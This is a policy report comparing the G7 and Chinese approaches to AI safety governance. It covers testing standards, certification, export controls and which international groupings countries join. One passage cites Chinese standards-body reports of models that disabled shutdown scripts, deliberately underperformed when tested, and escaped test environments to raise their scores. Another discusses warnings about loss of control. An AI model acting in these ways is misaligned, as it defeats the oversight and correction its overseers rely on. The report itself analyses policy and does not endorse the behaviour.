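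| Incident reports | Companies should share information and work towards reporting; they state whether they use incident reports to find risks | Calls for systems of early warning and emergency response | Providers that find illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Labelling | Watermarks or similar methods where feasible | Better tools for recognising and tracing content | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data |
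| Political content | Developers should assess threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation | Treats illegal output and poor alignment with values as safety risks | Content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion |
| Open-weight models | No separate action; developers should protect model weights from theft | Users can remove safeguards, and no fix reaches every copy | Duties fall on those who offer a service to the public in China |
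| Legal force | Voluntary | Guidance | Binding in China |

The two tracks' technical concerns overlap more than their politics might suggest. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose once they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. Western evaluators worry about the same behaviour. Scientists from both sides also write joint warnings about misuse. At a London meeting in April 2026, participants including Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked on a statement about cyberattacks and biological misuse. It warned that attackers with limited skills and no state backing could have some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

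But the two tracks differ in which rules are binding. China's binding rules mainly police content, and it addresses the most severe risks mostly through guidance. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of those binding rules. The EU has gone further than the other G7 members in making rules on severe risks binding. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers to request information from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. European officials can therefore learn little from a Chinese approval about the severe risks they have to police, and Chinese officials would find almost nothing about political content in a European safety file.

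The rows on incidents cover different things, though they look similar. Under the 2023 Chinese measures, illegal content triggers a report, and that content could be a banned political statement. The Hiroshima questionnaire has a yes-or-no question on whether a company uses incident reports, including other companies', to identify risks. Neither text would require a Chinese developer to warn a Canadian institute that the developer's model had helped with a cyberattack.

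TC260 is unusually frank about the risks of open-weight models, given how many of them Chinese companies publish. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules. The shared language for AI openness that G7 ministers adopted in May could help with both problems. If developers used the same terms to describe what they had released, testers in China and the G7 countries could judge which safeguards a user can remove.

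### How seriously does China take loss of control?

The strongest recent evidence is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by a writer using the name Qing Yuan, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

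*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The meaning of the key phrase is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

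The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. But TC260 had given a similar warning two months earlier, writing that AI was showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace and that people should watch whether its speed and direction could go beyond human control. TC260's framework also calls for research into common principles on catastrophic risk. However, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

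A country may also take a danger seriously in print without being able to measure it. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledged gaps in compliance testing when the framework came out. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang said China urgently needed more routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

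The essay's plan for cooperation is also cautious. Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and lists joint risk assessment among the fields where mistrust between major powers has made progress difficult. On this evidence, a Western official could raise loss of control with Chinese counterparts without having to persuade them that the risk is real, but there is little reason to think Beijing would share the results of a worrying test.

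### What an ISO/IEC certificate covers

Both tracks already use the same international standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI, which first met in Beijing in 2018. The United States runs its secretariat, and China and all seven G7 countries take part. In October, G7 digital ministers named ISO and IEC among the bodies whose work they could use, 春夏冬 reported. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also favour developing AI standards in global bodies, but want poorer countries to have better access to the process so that the standards don't serve only rich countries' needs.

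This committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines that keep an organisation's use or development of AI under control. China adopted the text as a national standard, GB/T 45081, in 2024.

A company seeking a certificate first decides which of its activities the system will cover. It sets a policy, assigns responsibility to named people, assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people outside the company, and chooses measures to deal with them. It then has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An outside auditor first examines the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller check each year.

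The certificate covers the organisation's routines and does not certify any model. The standard contains no maximum rate of harmful answers and no test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A developer could follow a good procedure for reviewing cyber risks, decide to accept a high risk, and keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover only one department or product, so a buyer has to read its scope.

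From this, a hospital buying software from abroad can still infer that the supplier keeps records and has someone in charge of complaints. Chinese and French auditors would look for nearly the same things, so the supplier doesn't need to build two systems. But an AI institute testing whether a model will deceive its users would have to start from scratch.

### Mapping one framework onto another

A mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST has published crosswalks between its AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and has worked on others with Japan and Singapore. A company that follows one framework can use a crosswalk to see what else the other requires.

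No official crosswalk between the Hiroshima code and China's framework appears to exist. One could build an indirect crosswalk by mapping NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001, and then to the Chinese edition of that standard. It would cover the general management duties that all these texts contain but omit TC260's detailed lists of risks, which are the part worth comparing. Chinese guidance can also become binding so quickly that a crosswalk accurate today could soon match a voluntary practice with a legal duty.

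Chinese companies' industry commitments may be easier to match with the Hiroshima code than China's official framework is, because they too are promises by companies. On 26 July 2025 the state testing body CAICT and other members of the Chinese association CnAISDA released AI safety commitments that added international cooperation and frontier risks to a December 2024 version. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). Comparing the commitments with the eleven Hiroshima actions would take much less time than finding out whether companies keep either set.

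The OECD has made that second job slightly easier on the G7 side. In version 2.0 of the questionnaire, a company can link its answers to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools and metrics, so a reader may be able to see which test the company used, not just that it tested. If Chinese signatories named their tests the same way, a mapping could compare practices as well as headings.

### A worked example: 5 per cent and 40 per cent

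Two institutes can agree on what a model must not do and still report very different failure rates. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of giving a forbidden answer on every attempt, independent of its other attempts. An institute that asks each question once would report a failure rate of about 5 per cent. One that asks each question ten times, and records a failure if any answer is forbidden, would report about 40 per cent.

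The chance that one answer is acceptable is 0.95. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten are acceptable is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one forbidden answer is therefore:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The second institute reports 40 per cent. With 100 attempts per question, the figure would be above 99 per cent.

Both institutes' methods are reasonable, since a single attempt resembles an ordinary user who asks once, while ten attempts are closer to an attacker who keeps trying. But as in the institute network's pilot, the choice of method can decide whether a model passes. Under TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services, a model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse. Assuming the invented model refused whenever it did not give a forbidden answer, it would just pass if testers asked each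 question once, and clearly fail if they asked ten times and counted any forbidden answer as a failure.

The institutes can't simply use the formula to convert one figure into the other. It assumes that every question has the same 5 per cent chance of producing a forbidden answer. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of the questions always produce one and the rest never do. Ten attempts would then give the same 5 per cent as one. Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes, so the institutes would need each other's results question by question. They would also have to settle the following:

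1. **Attempts.** They need the same number of attempts per question, and the same rule for whether one failure counts or the average does.
2. **Language.** They should use the same languages and checked translations, since the institute network found weaker safeguards outside English.
3. **Tools.** A model with web search or the ability to run code can do things that the bare model can't. Filters around the model matter too, because a company may sell a better-protected service than the version it lets people download.
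4. **Grading.** They need the same definition of a forbidden answer and comparable markers. If one institute's automated judge missed half the forbidden answers at random, the invented model's rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent on single attempts, and from 40 to about 22 per cent on ten.
5. **Model version.** For an open-weight model they can compare a digital fingerprint of the file. For a closed one they depend on the developer to confirm that both tested the same version.

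The number of questions also matters. An institute that saw 10 failures in 200 questions would report a failure rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent. If a second institute found 8 per cent on a similar sample, the two results would not necessarily conflict.

### Why common methods are not enough

Mutual recognition means that one authority accepts tests or certificates issued under another. This goes further than consulting a foreign report, because the government lets the foreign result replace a check of its own. Even if the two sides' methods matched perfectly, the government would still need to settle whether it trusts the tester, whether it can see the evidence, and who is responsible for a mistake.

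Governments need to trust that a tester is both skilled and independent. For ordinary products, they often rely on accreditation, in which a national body checks that a laboratory is competent to carry out a particular test. China's accreditation service and its G7 counterparts take part in the same international recognition arrangements, which helps with certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001. But an accreditor needs a settled test to judge a laboratory against. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among subjects that still need research, so accreditors do not yet have much to check.

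The testers' independence is harder to establish. CAICT belongs to China's industry ministry, and the American centre, CAISI, openly promotes US interests. Either could test a domestic company's model honestly, but officials in the other country would have reason to wonder whether it would have told them about a bad result.

They could answer that question only by looking at the evidence. To check a surprising pass, a regulator needs the prompts, the logs and enough access to the model to repeat the test. For a harmless test on an open-weight model, the institutes can provide all of this. For a closed model tested on weapons knowledge, the developer would have to give foreign officials access to the model, and the first government would have to share material that could help an attacker. Companies are uneasy about sharing much less than this. According to Digital Policy Alert, participants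 in the trial of the Hiroshima questionnaire raised concerns about how others would use their answers and whether sensitive information would stay confidential.

Recognizing another country's tests raises the question of who is liable when a test turns out to be wrong. For example, a laboratory in Beijing might pass a model, and a German company might use it on the strength of that result, only for the model to leak customers' medical records. The customers could try to hold the German company or the developer responsible, but they would find it much harder to pursue the laboratory. The German authorities would have to explain why they had relied on its test. An agreement would need to settle who pays, how quickly each side must report a new flaw, and whether either can suspend recognition at once. It would also need a rule for updates, since a certificate for last month's model may be little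 evidence that the current version is safe.

Qing Yuan thinks this is still far off. Standards for auditing algorithms, rules on moving data across borders and systems for grading risk all lack a basis for mutual recognition, Qing argues, because countries give different weight to fairness, safety and development. Flaws in models are a more urgent case. Qing reports that in 2026, defects in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and conflicting disclosure rules delayed the response. The essay does not name the models, so the claim is hard to check, but the problem is plausible and affects both tracks equally.

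### What could count, and what could not

Management certificates and many descriptions of technical risk are already compatible between the two tracks. A Chinese developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a respected auditor could reasonably offer it to a Japanese customer. Testers could also use TC260's account of models that deceive evaluators to plan a test in London, or use a published test from London to examine a Chinese model. Neither would require government recognition.

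Labels for AI-generated content could be made compatible with moderate effort. Chinese law requires visible and hidden labels, and the digest 网信产业动态周报 reports that transparency duties under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The technical formats differ, but an image file can carry more than one hidden label. In May the G7 ministers planned expert talks on detecting synthetic content, which might improve France's open-source "Meta-detector", a tool that combines several detectors. Anyone could add a detector that reads Chinese labels. The remaining disagreement would be about privacy and who may trace content to its author.

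Reports of software flaws and tests for dangerous cyber or biological abilities could also become comparable, though this would be harder. Both sides fear the same outcomes, and neither would give up much by agreeing on what counts as a serious flaw. For biological tests, governments would probably have to accept summaries instead of full results. Tests for loss of control could become comparable too, but only once the science is further along.

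The two tracks test political content for conflicting purposes. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square does what Chinese regulators want. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and counted it as a fault when they repeated Communist Party narratives. Changing the sample size or grading method could not reconcile these tests, because the same answer raises a model's score in one and lowers it in the other.

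Export controls divide the two sides in a similar way. The safety risks in TC260's framework include foreign controls that cut off the supply of chips and software, while Washington defends its controls as protecting national security. If a risk score included secure access to chips, Beijing would see better Chinese access as lowering the risk, and Washington would see it as raising the risk.

The essay in *Qiushi* calls for more interoperable rules and ethical standards but rejects a single regulatory template, and no G7 government would accept China's rules on political content. Testers can work around these differences by publishing separate results for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and content, so that foreign officials could use the results relevant to them.

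## How do offers of models, chips and training shape which track countries join?

Only a handful of governments have an institute that could use another country's safety tests. Most worry first about whether their ministries, hospitals and companies can get good AI models, chips to run them and people who know how to use them. The United States and China own most of the world's AI computing power, and in 2026 both moved to restrict what foreigners can get from them.

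These offers and restrictions influence which groups countries join, but they don't split countries cleanly into two sides. At least nine countries belong to both WAICO and the Friends Group, which supports the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Only Kazakhstan is known to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI and chip supply chains.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

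On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Constantin, it cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak. The order barred non-Americans from using both models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them worldwide, so American customers lost access too.

Anthropic then negotiated with the Commerce Department, which lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began returning on 1 July.

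The order made no exception for allies. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the UK had all joined Pax Silica before June, but their citizens still lost access to the models. Customers regained access when Washington lifted the controls, but it kept the power to cut them off again.

Cameron Kerry of Brookings wrote on 1 July that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. It may have deterred companies, but it seems to have deterred governments less. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined Pax Silica on 25 and 26 June, while the controls were still in force. They had probably decided to join weeks earlier, but none is known to have pulled out.

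### Trusted partners and a US-led coalition

G7 leaders discussed AI in Évian on 17 June, five days after the order, including the idea that "trusted partners" would keep access to leading American models. The controls ended two weeks later, which removed the most urgent reason for such a scheme. As of early December, neither the US government nor the G7 appears to have published a scheme with criteria or a list of partners.

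Any scheme for access to models would require Washington to decide whether to approve whole countries or individual companies. If it approved countries, access would depend on alliances, and a bank in Nairobi might be refused because Kenya had signed the WAICO agreement. If it approved companies, the bank could qualify based on its own security, but somebody would have to check thousands of applicants.

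At the same lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Constantin's account of the closed meeting relies on people who spoke anonymously to the broadcaster CNBC. One of them said Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and on the use of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

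OpenAI's Sam Altman instead proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. China could in principle join such a forum, but it could hardly join a coalition whose members had agreed to keep chips from it.

Carney reportedly agreed that the US could lead such a coalition. Constantin doubts that the US government's readiness to act alone fits the collaborative arrangement the two executives described, and notes that France and the EU have their own approaches to regulation. The doubt is fair, because Anthropic's chief executive was asking other countries to rely on American leadership in the same week that the US government had switched off Anthropic's best products.

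No coalition under that name appears to have formed. The US has instead pursued the chips and components part through a group it had already set up.

### What Pax Silica offers

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. Members sign a non-binding declaration that sets shared expectations about trusted suppliers, secure infrastructure, screening of foreign investment and protection of sensitive technology. After the June summit in Washington, its signatories were 23 countries and the EU. At the summit, 35 countries, including the US, also signed a looser statement on AI opportunity that favours innovation-friendly regulation and support for start-ups.

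Some of the benefits are concrete. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, listed three projects in IANS's *AI security* (2026):

- a $50 million aid package for a logistics platform in Panama
- a "Foundry School", set up with Stanford University, to develop a curriculum in advanced manufacturing
- an economic security zone in the Philippines

The Panama platform is meant to speed up shipments of chips and minerals by recording where they came from and who has vouched for them. It will connect to systems that customs officials and port operators already use. If the pilot works, the State Department will extend it to other members, according to Tanner and colleagues.

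All three projects focus on making and moving goods, and none offers members access to a frontier model. Pax Silica therefore offers more to a country with a port, a mine or a factory than to one that mainly wants AI for its schools.

Countries also join for reasons that have little to do with AI. India signed in February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treats this as a sign that India and the United States were resetting ties after a turbulent year.

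On 31 October the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the US) announced more than $85 million to support access to reliable AI services in the Indo-Pacific, according to *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026). Its ministers criticised arbitrary export restrictions, apparently with China in mind, though the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the group was "not an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition".

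Two weeks later the State Department released the San Francisco Declaration, in which ten countries, including Japan and the UK, promised to protect the sensitive technology and infrastructure behind AI supply chains. *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes it as a message to Beijing before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for 19 November.

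### Renting chips from abroad

A new American rule on chips took effect the same day. Washington already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese laboratory could rent Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries and use them over the internet. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

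US chip licensing comes closer to forcing a choice than any of the declarations do. Suppose an operator in Malaysia wants to fill a new data centre with the best American chips and rent half of it to a Chinese developer. It now needs a licence, and if Washington refuses, it has to give up either the chips or the customer. The operator faces this problem whichever groups Malaysia's government joins.

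The rule may also affect what China can give away. If the Chinese developer Moonshot loses all access to rented foreign chips, it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Countries that rely on free Chinese models would then wait longer for new ones, even if China's policy did not change.

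### What China offers

In June, Stan summed up the Chinese offer as cheap or free models for the developing world. China also offers training, centres for applying AI and weather-warning software. At the Shanghai conference in July, China's planning agency released a collection of AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

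An open-weight model protects a country from a cut-off like the one in June, and a ministry can adapt it to a local language and run it on its own machines.

Running a free model still takes chips, electricity and engineers. China has far less computing power than the US, and its developers have been renting more of it abroad, so China can share models more easily than large amounts of computing power. A country with no data centre of its own could download a leading Chinese model and still have to rent American chips to run it.

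Anyone in any country can download these models. Joining WAICO gives a country no extra right to them, so they can't be the direct reason for joining. They might encourage membership indirectly, if officials who already use Chinese software want help with it or a say in the standards it follows. The training places announced in Shanghai don't appear to depend on membership either.

### China's own export controls

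China proposed its own restrictions on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, among them some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Its effect would depend on how a foreign customer gets the technology, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains:

| How a foreign customer gets Chinese AI | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
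| From an open-source release or paper that is already public | Exempt |
| From a new open-source export of a listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| From a company that deploys a restricted model abroad | Covered by the controls |

China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

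These exemptions cover most of what developing countries use now. The draft would matter more for later models, because officials could refuse even a simplified licence. It would most affect a government that wants a Chinese company to install a restricted model in a national data centre. That government could still use the model through an app, but the company could then cut off access, a weakness the June order exposed in American services.

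The Chinese draft is milder than the June order because it was published for comment before taking effect and leaves existing open models alone. But a country that turns to China because American access is unreliable would be relying on another government that is building the legal means to restrict access.

### Who belongs to what

Membership lists offer a rough test of whether countries are choosing sides. The most recent full list of Friends Group members used here is in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. For Pax Silica, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 of the 24 signatories, and Tanner and colleagues name the other three (Chile, El Salvador and Panama). SESEC names 37 of WAICO's 38 signatories.

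| Group | Date of list | Members | Also in WAICO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends Group | 29 October 2025 | 57 countries and the EU | 8 | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| Institute network | July 2026 | 9 countries and the EU | 1 (Kenya) | UK AI Security Institute |
| Pax Silica | 26 June 2026 | 23 countries and the EU | 1 (Kazakhstan) | The National; Tanner and colleagues |
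| WAICO | 31 July 2026 | 37 countries | | SESEC |

The eight countries in both the Friends Group and WAICO are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Vietnam. A ninth country, Kazakhstan, has since begun taking part in the Friends Group, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Japan’s Minister of Communications Welcomes Kazakhstan’s Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process*.

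The true number could be higher, because twelve more countries had joined the Friends Group by August 2026. Kazakhstan appears to be one of them, and Peru and Switzerland, which are not in WAICO, sent ministers to the group's March meeting. If the other nine had all signed the WAICO agreement, the total would be 18.

The next table shows the nine countries, with Brazil and India for comparison. The Friends Group dates come partly from *News & Updates* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

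| Country | Friends Group | Institute network | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | After October 2025 | No | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Kenya | May 2024 | Yes | No | July 2026 |
| Brunei | May 2024 | No | No | July 2026 |
| Cambodia | September 2024 | No | No | July 2026 |
| Vietnam | December 2024 | No | No | July 2026 |
| Laos | By February 2025 | No | No | July 2026 |
| Serbia | By February 2025 | No | No | July 2026 |
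| Indonesia | 2025 | No | No | July 2026 |
| Malaysia | 2025 | No | No | July 2026 |
| Brazil | Observer at March 2026 meeting | No | No | July 2026 |
| India | By February 2025 | No | February 2026 | No |

No country is in all four groups.

### Are countries choosing sides?

Support for the G7's code did not put governments off WAICO. Excluding G7 and EU member states, the Friends Group had 26 members in October 2025, and eight of them (31 per cent) signed the WAICO agreement the following summer. Of the other 136 UN members, with the same exclusions, 29 (21 per cent) signed. Serbia and Vietnam were still on the Friends Group's list in August, after signing.

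By contrast, only one of Pax Silica's 23 countries, Kazakhstan, signed the WAICO agreement. About four would have signed if they had been as likely to do so as any other UN member.

This doesn't show that the other 22 compared the two groups and rejected China's. Many are long-standing American allies that would probably not have joined a Chinese-led organisation in any case. The US also has a large say in who joins Pax Silica. Helberg told IANS that the coalition would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", whereas any state can join WAICO. Some of WAICO's members may have stayed out of Pax Silica because they weren't invited.

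Most of WAICO's members aren't balancing between these groups. Twenty-eight of the 37 are on none of the other three lists, even counting Kazakhstan as a Friends Group member. Those 28 include Russia, Iran and Cuba, which are under heavy American sanctions, but also Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa, which are not.

Governments freely join groups in both tracks when membership demands little of them, but rarely when it involves supply chains. This supports a limited version of the claim that countries are choosing sides. They are choosing sides, or having sides chosen for them, over chips, minerals and infrastructure, and much less over principles for governing AI.

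### Kazakhstan: two signatures in three weeks

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed up to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June. On 16 July he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives AI infrastructure as the stated aim of joining and also mentions high-tech manufacturing. The government's summary of the WAICO agreement emphasises civilian cooperation, narrower gaps in technology, and common approaches to standards and safety. The two sets of aims overlap, and Kazakhstan's official foreign policy is to keep useful relations with competing powers.

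Washington may not accept overlapping memberships for long. Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries behind the AI opportunity statement, warning that taking part in Pax Silica could be incompatible with membership of competing initiatives. The draft was undated, and the department had not publicly adopted its position when The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) discussed it later that month. If the US sent and enforced such a letter, Kazakhstan would be the first country to have to choose.

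Kazakhstan's minerals give it bargaining power. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. It also processes beryllium, tantalum and other metals that electronics makers need. Pax Silica would lose a useful supplier if it expelled Kazakhstan over its WAICO membership, which carries hardly any known duties.

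A compromise is therefore more likely than a complete break. Helberg said in January, before WAICO existed, that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", and distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing. The Times of Central Asia similarly expects WAICO membership to matter more for projects involving advanced technology or data than for mining. Kazakhstan might keep its place in mineral projects but wait longer for Washington to approve a data centre.

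### Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya

Indonesia joined the Friends Group in 2025 and sent a minister to its meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. Four months later, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the WAICO agreement. Sending an economic minister suggests that Indonesia saw WAICO at least partly as a way to get technology and investment. A report by the state news agency ANTARA described the founders' spread across four continents as an effort to build broader cooperation, and did not describe membership as a move towards China.

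Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica, and in Southeast Asia only Singapore and the Philippines have. Asia Society explains that governments in the region see membership as a bet on visible alignment with Washington as well as a way to gain practical benefits. In a 2026 survey it cites, 76.8 per cent of respondents in the Philippines said they would pick the US over China if forced to choose. Where opinion is more divided, joining Pax Silica would be a bigger political risk than supporting a G7 code that few voters have heard of.

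Brazil has formally joined only WAICO, on the Chinese track, but it also attends meetings of the G7 track. It was an observer at the Friends Group's Tokyo meeting, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), and France involved it in the discussions around the Évian summit. Its attendance suggests that its government wants to hear from both sides before it supports the G7's code.

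Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the institute network, and it was an early member of the Friends Group. Kenyan specialists help design and mark the network's tests, but there is no record of them running models themselves. If WAICO gave Kenya computing power or training, Kenyan testers could do more in the network, provided the other institutes remained comfortable sharing their work with a WAICO member.

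The official reasons for joining are mostly too general to test. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry says membership reflects a growing commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. It doesn't mention the US, the G7 or a choice between blocs. A government that was quietly choosing China would probably say much the same, so such statements are weak evidence either way.

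### Japan's offers

The G7 track has its own programme of training and aid, much of it carried out by Japan. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI partnerships with Southeast Asia and Central Asia, both launched in late 2025, and plans for training and better AI governance in Africa. The Central Asian partnership combines training with legal advice and closer cooperation through the Hiroshima process.

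In March 2026 Japan invited AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam for a week. By the end of July, five of the seven had signed the WAICO agreement. The invitation evidently didn't stop those five from joining the Chinese organisation, but it may have helped them stay in touch with the G7.

Six of the seven Southeast Asian countries in WAICO, all but Myanmar, also support the Hiroshima process. Japan has offered training in Africa too, but Kenya is the only one of WAICO's 13 African members on the Friends Group's October 2025 list. Japan's long-standing ties with Southeast Asia probably explain more of this regional difference than any single offer.

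### Middle powers that want other suppliers

Some middle powers have concluded that they should depend less on both the United States and China. In June, Canada announced a plan to help such countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, shortly before Carney reportedly accepted the idea of an American-led coalition. Canada can hold both positions if it wants the United States to lead on rules but wants more suppliers for its own use. Not all close American allies have signed up to Pax Silica. Canada is missing from the June list of signatories, and France and Italy are covered only through the EU.

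Japan has made smaller arrangements with other middle powers. It agreed with India in 2025 to work on AI projects that would strengthen both countries' autonomy, and the two held their first strategic dialogue on AI in April 2026. That same month, Japan and France agreed to set up high-level talks on AI. Their joint statement covers safety, the use of AI for security, and training in other countries. All three governments also work with Washington, so they are seeking less dependence without leaving the American side.

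*Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, published in October 2026 by the London think tank Chatham House, discusses Britain's possible role. The UK starts from a good position because it coordinates the institute network, its own institute can test some frontier models before release, and its technology secretary spoke in April of working with other middle powers on AI security. The UK could help countries judge a model before they build public services on it.

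The British institute's early access comes from voluntary agreements, though, and the most important are with American companies. In a dispute like the one in June, the UK might be unable to share what it knew about a model, or even to keep testing it. Testing also doesn't increase the supply of chips.

Middle powers have so little of the world's computing power that they would find it hard to match the leading models alone. Before pooling what they have, they would need to agree on where to build, who pays and whose companies benefit. They could reduce the danger of being cut off more cheaply. A government can keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve, buy from more than one supplier, and write its software so that it can switch between them. A hospital with such a reserve would have had worse answers for 18 days in June but could have kept operating.

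## Where do the G7 governments and China still negotiate together?

All seven G7 governments still meet China at the UN and in the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies. Canada, Japan and the US also meet it in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The US holds direct talks with China too, without the other six G7 countries. Those talks produced the most specific promises of 2026, including a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. No known agreement from any of these forums limits what either side can build.

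### The UN: a dialogue, a panel and the Security Council

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

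Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' priority suits China, whose international offer centres on training and access. The United States took part only at working level, sending a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

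The dialogue is a non-binding forum for discussion. In the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants thought the dialogue gave developing countries their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third. António Guterres, who pressed in Geneva for a global system of governance, finishes his term as secretary-general in December 2026, before the second session.

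The UN's scientific panel on AI has a three-year mandate and 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel peace laureate. In its first report, the panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel also warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

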